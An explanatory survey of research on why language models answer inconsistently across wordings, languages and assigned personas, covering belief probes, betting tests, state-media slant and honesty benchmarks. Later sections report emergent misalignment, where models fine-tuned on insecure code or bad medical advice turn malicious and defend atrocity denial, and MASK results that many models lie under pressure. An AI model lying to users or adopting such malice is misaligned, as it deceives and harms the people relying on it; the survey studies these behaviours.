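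In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They asked for both the larger and the smaller item, named the two in both orders, and separately asked for the figures, such as each river's length. The smallest models were barely better than chance at the comparisons, even though the figures they gave usually implied the right answer. The order of the names strongly affected the answers. For example, Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their figures, especially when those figures were accurate. Writing out the reasoning first helped models of every size.

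A small model may give a greater length for the Nile than for the Danube, then pick the Danube when asked which river is longer. These answers conflict, but the second is poor evidence that the model also believes the Danube is longer, because it may depend mostly on which name came first in the question.

### Opinions about policy

Questions of opinion have no answer key, so a tester can check little besides consistency. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used 239 policy statements from voting-advice applications, which match voters to parties based on how the voters rate such statements. Four kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, such as changing "request" to "make a request for", and two reversed it. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated each version 30 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly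 agree).

Gemma 3 12B's ratings of the same text typically differed by about 0.3 points. Rewording the text without changing its meaning moved the average rating by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and changing the policy moved it by 1.6 to 1.8. Wording therefore had a real effect, but a smaller one than content.

Huang and colleagues also counted flips, in which a model clearly took opposite sides on a statement and its paraphrase, or the same side on a statement and its reversal. Depending on the rewrite, the flip rate ranged from 3.5 to 27 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and from 0 to 14.3 per cent for Qwen3 14B. Reversals caused more flips than paraphrases. The bar for "clearly" is low, since an average rating of 4.5 can count as agreement and 3.5 as disagreement. The count leaves out any pair in which one version got no clear rating. Qwen3 14B clearly took a side on only about half of the statements, while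 Gemma 3 4B did on nearly all of them. The larger models may flip less partly because their ratings are more often near the middle.

An unstable answer may show that a model has no settled opinion, rather than two opinions. Suppose its ratings of a wealth tax, on a scale from 1 to 7, average 4.4 in one wording and 3.6 in another. A small effect of unusual phrasing would explain the difference without two opposing beliefs. If the model did have two opinions, we would expect ratings near 7 under one recognisable group of wordings and near 1 under another, with matching answers to related questions in each case. The format of a question can also make a model appear to have an opinion. Röttger and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that models' answers to a political questionnaire depended on how the prompt told them to choose among the listed options.

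Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the wording takes effect. They ran a model on the original statement, saved some of its activations, and inserted these while the model processed the rewritten statement. If the original rating returns, the inserted activations are enough to produce it. Inserting the complete outputs of middle and late layers at the last token of the prompt restored the rating best. But a layer's output at the last token sums up most of what the model has computed about the prompt, so inserting it comes close to inserting the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't find where the sensitivity to wording begins. The method also can't determine whether a model has two opinions or none.

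### From a probability to a bet

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, compared what seven models believed with how they updated and how they bet. In the first experiment, a model estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then saw the remaining measurements and estimated it again. The model also estimated how probable the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes (a) and if not (b). If p is the first estimate, Bayes' theorem gives the second:

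a·p / [a·p + b·(1 − p)].

With p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the second estimate should be 0.63. The second estimates typically differed from the required figure by about 24 percentage points for the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, and by about 50 for the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Poor estimates of a and b could by themselves cause such a mismatch. But for six of the seven models, the second estimate, made with the extra evidence, also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

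In the second experiment, the models gave probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then bet on the same questions at odds implied by the site's forecasts. A model that gives "yes" a higher probability than the odds imply should bet on "yes". Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side. But six of the seven models always chose the right side in a control test with a fair coin, so most of them could handle the betting task.

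Only the betting prompt showed the market's probability, so the two prompts did not contain the same evidence. A model could reasonably move its estimate towards the market's and make a smaller bet, but it would have to move past the market's figure to switch sides. The wording of the prompt is a more plausible cause of the switches. The betting prompt that Pal and colleagues published includes a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no", while their coin-toss prompt shows both. The directions of the bets were fairly stable, correlating at about 85 to 90 per cent between two versions of the task with different goals. The models seem to have bet in a consistent way that didn't follow their stated probabilities.

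In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed and changed only the payoffs and their description. In one case, the model decides whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. Eight framings presented such choices as insurance, bets, trades and so on. Six small models first estimated the probability from the evidence alone, then gave a probability and a decision together.

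When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning payoffs in the prompt also shifted that probability by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance would explain. These failures are separate, because a model can change its estimate, or keep it and not act on it. Written reasoning cut the contradictory decisions to 5–8 per cent in three of the models, but it did not reliably stop the probabilities from shifting. Framing also affects people's choices. Smolin and Wilder found the effect largely absent in the strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Terra.

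A decision that seems to contradict a belief may also reflect a value. Li and colleagues selected eight scenes because models so often attended to a person or animal before an object. Qwen3.5-27B always judged correctly that the object was in more danger, but it still attended to the person or animal first in 58 per cent of conversations. When the researchers inserted into models' reasoning a rule that people or animals come before property, such choices rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. A model that follows this rule can leave a camera in the water without believing that the camera is safe. Bets with stated payoffs are better evidence of a conflict between beliefs and decisions because such values have less influence on them.

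### "Do I believe that?"

Sometimes rewording leads a model to answer a different question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when X was false.

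Nguyen and Salim think the models make these errors because they mistakenly check whether X is true when the user has asked only what the user believes. In a sample of responses with written reasoning, 43 per cent mainly checked whether X was true. On false claims, those responses were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent for "believe" and similar verbs, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent.

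Because "yes" was always the right answer, an instruction that just made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. To guard against this, Nguyen and Salim ran a further experiment in which they intervened inside Llama 3.1 8B to weaken the influence of the claim's words on its answer. The model's accuracy about the user's beliefs rose from 74 to 82 per cent, while its accuracy about whether the claims were true fell by only one point. The other nine models benefited little or not at all. Task confusion is therefore a well-supported explanation for many of the errors, but probably not for all of them.

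Wording can also affect whether a model accepts a user's claim. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) presented false claims in 19 forms to 18 models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and claims in baby talk were more persuasive than most other forms, while reports such as "My brother believes ..." were less persuasive. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because a brother's opinion is weaker evidence than a reference book, but baby talk doesn't make a claim more likely to be true.

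### What a flip means

Suppose a chatbot answers yes to one wording of a question about warfarin and no to another. If repeated sampling shows that the difference is more than noise, the tester can ask the chatbot to restate each question, then clarify any wording it has misread. If the answers then agree, the difference came from a misreading.

If the difference remains, the tester should try more paraphrases, the negated claim, and a request for a probability. A chatbot with no view will tend to give scattered answers, agree with both the claim and its negation, or report a probability that varies from one wording to the next. In a real conflict, the answers agree within each group of wordings but differ between groups. For example, under one group of wordings, the chatbot puts the chance that ibuprofen raises the risk at 95 per cent and advises against taking it. Under another, it understands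 the question just as well but puts the chance at 5 per cent and recommends the drug. The paraphrase studies did not run all these checks on the same questions, so their flip rates can include noise, misreadings and guesses as well as conflicts of belief.

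## Different answers in different languages

Translating a question changes the context much more than paraphrasing it does, because it replaces every word. The answer may also draw on different training texts, since a model learns from Russian pages as well as English ones. The capital of Azerbaijan is Baku in every language, and a model that says so in English but names another city in Korean has made a mistake. It is less clear who invented the radio. Russians tend to credit Alexander Popov and Italians Guglielmo Marconi, and a model can learn both versions.

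### Facts lost in translation

Ahmad and colleagues tested how often language models that judge a claim correctly in English misjudge it in another language. They presented 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English and seven other languages to eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and measured how strongly each model favoured "true" over "false" as the answer. On average, the models misjudged 15.7 per cent of the claims in another language that they had judged correctly in English. The share was highest for Mistral 7B, at 28.5 per cent, and lowest for Qwen 32B, at 9.7 per cent.

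Language probably doesn't explain all of this. A model that guesses right in English may guess wrong in Turkish, and a paraphrase in English would also reverse some answers. The translations came from an existing collection that Ahmad and colleagues did not check themselves. More capable models may be less affected by the change of language. *SWORD* (2026) compares which true and false statements a model judges correctly in each language. With false statements, the results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo split into Western and Asian language groups, while those for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed stable.

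Manev had four open models complete statements about people and places in their own words. The models did this in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean, ten times at each of two temperatures, and another model then put the answers into a standard English form. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the answers in two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. By topic, the average was 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religions and 0.41 for occupations.

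These distances are not error rates, because some questions have more than one right answer and Manev deliberately included disputed cases. The small samples also inflate the distances. Questions about capitals may show small distances partly because a model that knows a capital names it every time, so chance adds little to the distance.

### From a name to an answer

Suppose someone asks a model in Japanese for the capital of France. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) adopts an account from earlier research in which the model maps the Japanese name, *Furansu*, to an internal representation of France that other languages share. The model then retrieves Paris and turns that into the Japanese *Pari*. It can go wrong at any of these three steps.

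Liu and colleagues tested whether models that translate names well also answer more consistently across languages. They asked twelve models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and separately asked them to translate the names in those facts. For each pair of languages, they measured what share of the facts a model got right in at least one language it got right in both. In every model, this share correlated at above 0.7 with how well the model translated the names of the things it was asked about. When a model couldn't translate any of the names in a fact in either direction, it rarely got that fact right in both languages.

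This could simply mean that models are better at everything in some languages. To test whether unrecognised names cause the failures, Liu and colleagues added the English name in brackets, so that the Japanese question contained "*Furansu* (France)". The share of facts right in both languages rose from 74 to 82 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 39 to 55 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo, whose training text is mostly English. Unrecognised names therefore seem to cause some of the failures, but not all of them. Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one name, in at least one direction, in 99 per cent of cases, but it gave the right answer in both languages in only 60 per cent of all cases.

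Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ...", wrote only the name in one of 52 other languages, and compared the model's predictions with those for the all-English sentence. Predictions generally changed more when the other language was less like English, and in two of the three types of model, a difference in script had the largest effect. A name in an unfamiliar script was enough to disturb the models' recall, though these models were small and are now old.

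A model can also recognise a name in one language but lack a fact about it in that language. Training on a Bulgarian page about a village teaches the model to predict Bulgarian words about the village, but doesn't require it to learn the Korean ones. Howe and Wingate cite two studies of this problem. Goldman and colleagues tested leading models on facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia, and found that models that answered without reasoning first consistently failed to recall those facts in other languages. Ifergan and colleagues counted the facts that models with about 7 billion parameters know in at least one language, and found over three times as many as the models know in an average language.

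### Knowledge a model has but does not use

Sometimes a model has a fact stored but doesn't give it in its answer, even when only one language is involved. Calderon and colleagues, also cited by Howe and Wingate, found that leading models can correctly complete many facts in a Wikipedia-style passage that they cannot give in answer to a question.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for knowledge that models don't use in their answers by training a probe to tell true claims from false ones based on the models' activations. They scored both the probe and the models' own answers by the chance that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 50 per cent. Outside English, the models' answers scored 82 per cent and the probe scored 91. In English, the answers scored 87 and the probe scored 93.5. About half of the nearly 5-point gap between the models' answers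 in English and in other languages therefore arises because the activations carry less information about truth outside English, and the rest because the models use less of that information.

A probe can pick up information that plays no part in a model's answers. To test whether the models could use this information, Ahmad and colleagues shifted and rotated the activations for claims in Arabic, for example, to match those for the same claims in English as closely as possible. They applied the same adjustment to every Arabic claim, so it could not reveal which ones were true. For Llama 3B in Arabic, the score of the model's own answers rose from 52 per cent, close to guessing, to 84. Across all the models and languages, the share of correct English judgements that became wrong in the other language fell from 15.7 to 12.3 per cent. Fitting the adjustment to mismatched translations made the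 models' answers much worse. Llama 3B's original answers in Arabic were therefore poor evidence of the information it held. Someone who thinks of belief as an inner state could say that the model had much of the belief but failed to express it.

Manev worked in the opposite direction and tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. To steer the model toward its Bulgarian answers, for example, Manev ran it on each question once with the answer it preferred in Bulgarian and once with the answer it preferred in English, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Manev averaged these differences to get a steering vector and added it to the model's activations as it answered new questions in English. On questions where the languages had disagreed, steering reduced the distance between the English and Bulgarian answers from 0.58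 to 0.50, and between the English and German answers from 0.52 to 0.44. Telling the model to answer as a typical Bulgarian or German reduced the distances slightly more, to 0.49 and 0.40.

Neither method added any new facts to the model, so it must already have been able to give many of the other language's answers in English. Manev concludes that the inconsistency comes partly from which answer the model selects. This is well supported for questions with several right answers, which were common in this test, but less clear for questions with only one, where a model may be wrong in one language because it lacks the fact in that language.

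In one setting, steering with the Bulgarian vector also made the answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36. The instruction barely affected ordinary facts, but it did change answers about customs. When Manev asked, for example, whether dinner is at about 7 or 10 in the evening, the model chose the German, Spanish or Bulgarian custom 33 per cent of the time without the instruction and 86 per cent with it. Steering left this figure at 33 per cent. A developer who used the instruction to make the model's factual answers agree across languages would therefore also change which country's customs the model assumes.

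### Identical languages, learned separately

Real languages differ in grammar, content and quantity of text, so it is hard to say why a model fails to carry a fact from one to another. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, removed all these differences. They used English web text and made several copies of a 16,384-token vocabulary. If "apple" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. Each copy served as a separate "language" with an equal share of the text. The languages had the same grammar and the same kind of content but no tokens in common, and the model started with no information about which tokens corresponded.

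Howe and Wingate wanted to know whether models would pool what they learned from the copies or learn the same content separately for each one, which is called compartmentalized learning. Separate learning would be especially bad for languages with little text. If a language makes up a fraction ε of the training data and training on the rest doesn't help the model learn it, the model may need 1/ε times as much data as it would if it trained on that language alone, or a hundred times as much for a language with 1 per cent of the data.

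They trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on up to eight copies. Models learned more slowly with more copies. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach the same prediction accuracy with eight copies as with one. Even after long training, models with more copies predicted less well. In a model with 15 million parameters, the final loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct next token), was 0.15 higher with two copies than with one, and 0.31 higher with four. This means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 14 per cent lower with two copies than with one, and 27 per cent lower with four.

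A good shared solution existed, but ordinary training from a random start didn't reach it. When Howe and Wingate gave each token, such as "apple", the same initial values in every copy, the model learned as fast as it did with one copy, even though training could have moved those values apart. They also trained a model on one copy, duplicated the values it had learned for each token, and continued training with several copies. The model recovered its earlier performance after only 2 per cent of the original number of steps.

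Howe and Wingate found that practice in translation usually didn't help models use what they had learned from one copy to make predictions in another. They added passages that gave the same text in two different copies. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most cases they became no better at predicting ordinary text.

With eight copies, enough translation did reduce the extra loss. In the billion-parameter model, the extra loss stayed at 0.35 to 0.44 while translations made up a quarter of the data or less, then fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 when they made up half or more. With two copies, more translation made the loss slightly worse. Training a small model to give the same text similar activations in every copy removed about 84 per cent of the extra loss with eight copies, 26 per cent with four, and none with two. Perhaps sharing becomes more worthwhile as the number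 of copies grows, but Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training models to give the same answers in different real languages.

Howe and Wingate then trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Early in training, a model with an ordinary shared vocabulary did little better than one whose two languages had no tokens in common, so at first it seems to have learned the languages almost separately.

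A further experiment used one language and two formats. A model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people. After training only on biographies, it recalled 84 per cent of the facts in a biography. When the training data also included the same facts as questions with answers, the model got nearly every question right, but its biography recall was only 19 per cent. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies raised biography recall to 52 per cent, so the formats had been competing for space in the model. This result is a small, artificial version of what Calderon and colleagues found in leading models.

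All these models are tiny by current standards, and Howe and Wingate trained most of them only once per setting. Their artificial languages also lack the links between real languages, such as shared numerals, borrowed words and pages that mix languages. They accept that the problem may disappear in larger models. Still, the result undermines the argument that a model which translates fluently must keep a single store of knowledge for all its languages.

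### When the sources disagree

Wikipedia's language editions sometimes give different accounts of the same fact. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang et al., 2026) used such cases to test eight models in five languages. When one edition lacked a fact, the models generally used the edition that had it, whatever the language of the question. When the editions conflicted, the models mostly followed the one in the language of the question. They could use evidence in another language, so a failure to understand it does not explain this preference.

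The language of a question also affects what models answer from memory. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. When asked about the radio, the models named Popov in 85 per cent of answers in Russian and 48 per cent in the other languages. When asked about the aeroplane, they named the Brazilian pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont in 81 per cent of answers in Portuguese and 66 per cent in the other languages, while the Wright brothers appeared in at least 98 per cent of answers either way. The amount of text about a person doesn't seem to explain the effect, which hardly changed when Guey and colleagues controlled for the length of each person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question.

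Few of these differences are contradictions. An answer that names Marconi and Popov is compatible with one that leaves Popov out, unless the second says that Marconi alone invented the radio. Only 4.6 per cent of all answers presented one person's claim as settled and mentioned no rival. Still, a student who asks only in English is less likely to learn about the dispute.

A model's answers to a contested question may differ between languages because of a local convention, a slant in the texts written in one language, or a developer's decision about what the model may say, and each cause calls for a different response.

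### Local conventions

The answers to some questions depend on a place the user hasn't mentioned. One of Manev's questions is what to do with a dozen empty plastic bottles. In Germany, the usual answer is to take them back to a shop for the deposit, while in much of the English-speaking world it is to put them out for recycling. A model that gives the first answer in German and the second in English is answering about two different places, so it hasn't contradicted itself.

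Language is only weak evidence of where someone lives, however. A person who asks in Spanish when to serve dinner may be in Madrid or in Mexico City. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) counts it as a failure to follow instructions when users have told the model who they are and the answer still changes with the language of the prompt. This is reasonable, because what users say about themselves is better evidence than the language they write in. A tester can remove the ambiguity by naming the country in the question.

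### Slanted sources

Differences between languages are harder to excuse when the question names the place and the events. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Half the statements supported Russia's position, such as that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and half supported Ukraine's. Chupilkin calculated a balance between −100 and 100 by subtracting average agreement with the Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the Russian ones. The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70) than in Swedish (−54), Russian (−45) or Mandarin (−43). Countries whose languages produced answers less favourable to Ukraine also tended to view Russia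 more favourably in surveys and to give Ukraine less aid.

The balance closest to zero was −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. This may have little to do with politics, because a model that understands a language poorly tends to rate both kinds of statement near the middle. That moves the balance towards zero, which looks like a shift towards Russia. Translation errors could have the same effect, and Chupilkin used only automated checks on the translations. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because there is far more text online in Russian than in Ukrainian.

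Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but does not examine that data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so for China, comparing a public collection of Chinese web text with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Long passages matched in 1.6 per cent of the web documents, and in up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copied text in the collection.

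Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra training on such text to test its effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the slant may therefore come from Chinese text in general, and the scripted articles add to it.

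The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because outsiders cannot change their training data. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. They also studied 37 countries whose languages have few speakers elsewhere, and found that commercial models' answers in the local language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Languages with little text online may be especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media supply up to 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

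Asking a model a question in a country's language doesn't always produce that country's view. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers four East Asian disputes, including the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and the Japanese call Takeshima. Models often favoured Korea when asked in Korean, but rarely favoured Japan when asked in Japanese. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese had little effect on which country four models favoured. The size of the effect seems to depend on the dispute, the model and the form of the question.

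### Restrictions by developers

A developer can also decide what a model says about a subject, for example by training it to refuse certain questions or by adding hidden instructions. Waight and colleagues mention xAI's acknowledgement that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered answers towards a particular political topic. To separate the effects of such decisions from the slant of the sources, a tester can compare different developers' models in the same language, then compare each model's answers across languages.

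*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measures both refusals and state-aligned answers in models that take images as well as text. The models presented matters as the Chinese state does in 16 per cent of cases with Chinese prompts and 6 per cent with English ones. They refused slightly less often in Chinese, at 3.4 per cent against 4.9 per cent in English. Refusals therefore can't explain the difference between the languages, although a developer could also train a model to give the official view instead of refusing.

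The shift between languages was about the same size whether or not the model came from China, although deliberate training of that kind should affect some developers' models more than others. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) also found all eleven models more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, including those from American companies. The sources explain such a widespread shift better than the developers do. A developer's restrictions can still make a model more or less favourable to China in both languages, which a comparison between languages would not show.

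## Different answers under assigned personas, and whose beliefs they are

A persona is a character that a model speaks as, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. Assigning a persona changes the supposed speaker of an answer, whereas translating the question does not. Suppose a prompt tells a model to be Charles Darwin, and the model says that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that Victorian physicists thought filled space. Without the prompt, the same model says that there is no aether. These answers show a conflict of belief only if the model believes what it says as Darwin and both answers come from the same believer.

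### Does the model believe it as Darwin?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, looks for signs of belief in role-playing models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five typical figures from the past, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 false claims that the person would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If a model took on Darwin's beliefs, only the claims he would have accepted should start to look truer to it, whereas both kinds should if playing Darwin merely made it worse at telling true from false.

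They changed the models' character in five ways:

- A system prompt described the person, the period, and the limits of what the person could know.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the conversation gave facts about the person's life without giving the name.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the person's voice.
- Open Character Training, a more thorough method, started from a short written account of the person's voice and outlook. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the account, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.
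- Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area becomes malicious in others. No historical figure was involved.

They then measured belief in three ways. A truth probe measured whether the model's internal representations of the false claims had become more like those of true statements, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. To test whether the model would defend a claim, they wrote the claim into the model's side of a conversation and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, a model that believes in the aether should take it into account when reasoning about light.

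| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the person's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 to 0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on answers, Llama answered as the persona 98 per cent of the time when asked for personal details such as its name and birthplace. Yet the training barely raised the probe's truth scores for the persona's false claims, and the model usually dropped those claims at the first challenge, often while still speaking as the character. The Darwin prompt describes a modest man who admits uncertainty, but playing a modest character doesn't explain why the models gave up false claims so easily, because they stood by true claims from the persona's era 65 per cent of the time.

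A system prompt alone made Llama identify as the persona every time, but the model defended the persona's false claims even less often than after fine-tuning. The prompt lowered the probe scores of both true and false statements. For all 15 personas, scores fell less for false claims the person would have accepted than for false claims the person would have rejected. The prompt therefore had some selective effect inside the model, but it did not make the accepted claims score as true on the probe.

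The biographical facts are a weaker test, because even 32 of them led Llama to identify as the persona only half the time. They also shifted Llama towards the claims that the person would have accepted, but facts about the other 14 personas had about three quarters as large an effect. Much of the effect in Llama may therefore come from mentioning any people from the past. In Qwen, only facts about the right person had this effect.

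### Training that changes more than speech

Open Character Training made the models much more committed. It also led Llama to deny facts unknown in the persona's day 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Probe scores for truths that the persona's era rejected fell as well, which suggests that the training did more than improve the performance of ignorance. All these effects were weaker in Qwen.

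Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began to express a wish to harm people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this by asking what sort of character would give the answers used in training. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the model more like a malicious character in general. This explanation fits the finding that the model does not become broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions.

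Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned Llama gave malicious answers to only 6 per cent of open-ended questions, but its probe scores rose by 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities and by 0.27 for praise of the people responsible. Scores for ordinary false statements barely changed. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. They trained one Llama to be Ada Lovelace and another on bad medical advice, using about 7,000 examples for each. The Lovelace model stood by its claims 3 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the misaligned model. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already play, while emergent misalignment changes part of the model's picture of the world.

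### What the tests can miss

The personas defended outdated science, while the misaligned models defended atrocity denial, so the subject may account for some of the difference. The measures also differ. The figures for Open Character Training show how much more the accepted claims rose than the rejected ones, at two different layers of the network, while the other figures in that column show only the size of a rise.

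The misaligned models also defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary ones, such as that Paris is in Germany, whose probe scores had hardly changed. Llama defended malicious falsehoods 56 per cent of the time and ordinary truths 35 per cent of the time. A model that has learned to give bad answers might defend false claims without believing them.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on simple facts, and it may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Llama's scores for the outdated claims averaged about 0.38 even before the fine-tuning, well above the 0 of a typical false statement. The probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. When statements appeared in chat format, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layer 30. One supporting result, that prompting did not specially lower the scores of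 truths the persona's era rejected, comes from layer 30 and so deserves less weight than the results from layer 56.

The probe and the behaviour agree to some extent. When challenged, the models fine-tuned on a person's answers stood by claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average about 7 per cent of the time, and those one standard deviation above average about 27 per cent of the time. This makes the case fairly strong that a model prompted to be Darwin doesn't believe in the aether, but the case that a misaligned model believes its falsehoods is weaker.

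### When a contradiction is not a lie

Tests of honesty rely on knowing what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the tester first elicits the model's belief, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief. The benchmark has over 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models lied readily under pressure.

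The contradiction is a lie only if the model still holds the first belief when it gives the second answer. If the prompt that applies the pressure also changes the belief, the model is sincere both times.

In one group of MASK examples, the system prompt supplies the facts, so the tester elicits no belief and assumes that the model accepts the prompt's story. In a case Smith and colleagues describe, the model is a secret service agent who knows of an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened its reply with "I snap to attention", described its own posture, and assured the President that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

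The system prompt described earlier, which told Gemini it was Qwen, poses the opposite problem. Smith and colleagues found that most of the models they asked considered such identity prompts far more plausible than the MASK prompts. The prompt seemed to have its lasting effect only when the identity was believable, and not when it was a politician or an obviously fictional character. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts what Gemini says without the prompt. A tester who assumed Gemini still held its usual belief would then wrongly record a lie.

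This seems to conflict with the finding that prompted personas hardly change what a model treats as true, but the two kinds of prompt provide very different evidence. A model has learned a great deal that counts against the aether, and a prompt about Darwin adds no evidence for it. The model has much less evidence about which company developed it, and a developer's system prompt is normally a good source on that. Smith and colleagues relied on behaviour and did not test the Qwen prompt with a truth probe, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

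MASK can also miss lies, because it checks only one proposition per example. In one case, it checked whether a church's assistant would admit that the staff knew about rodents. The assistant did, so MASK counted the answer as honest, even though the assistant had also made up a pest control company and a claim that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary.

### The author and the characters

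Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author. If a story has Linda ask David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows to predict the next line. In pretraining, it learns to do this for many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to. Marks and colleagues call this view the persona selection model. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes, just as it does for Linda. They are more cautious about attributing beliefs to the model itself.

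Part of the evidence for this theory is that internal features active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers strengthen them. The theory also explains some strange claims, because a model that draws on human characters to play the Assistant will sometimes give it a human body. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

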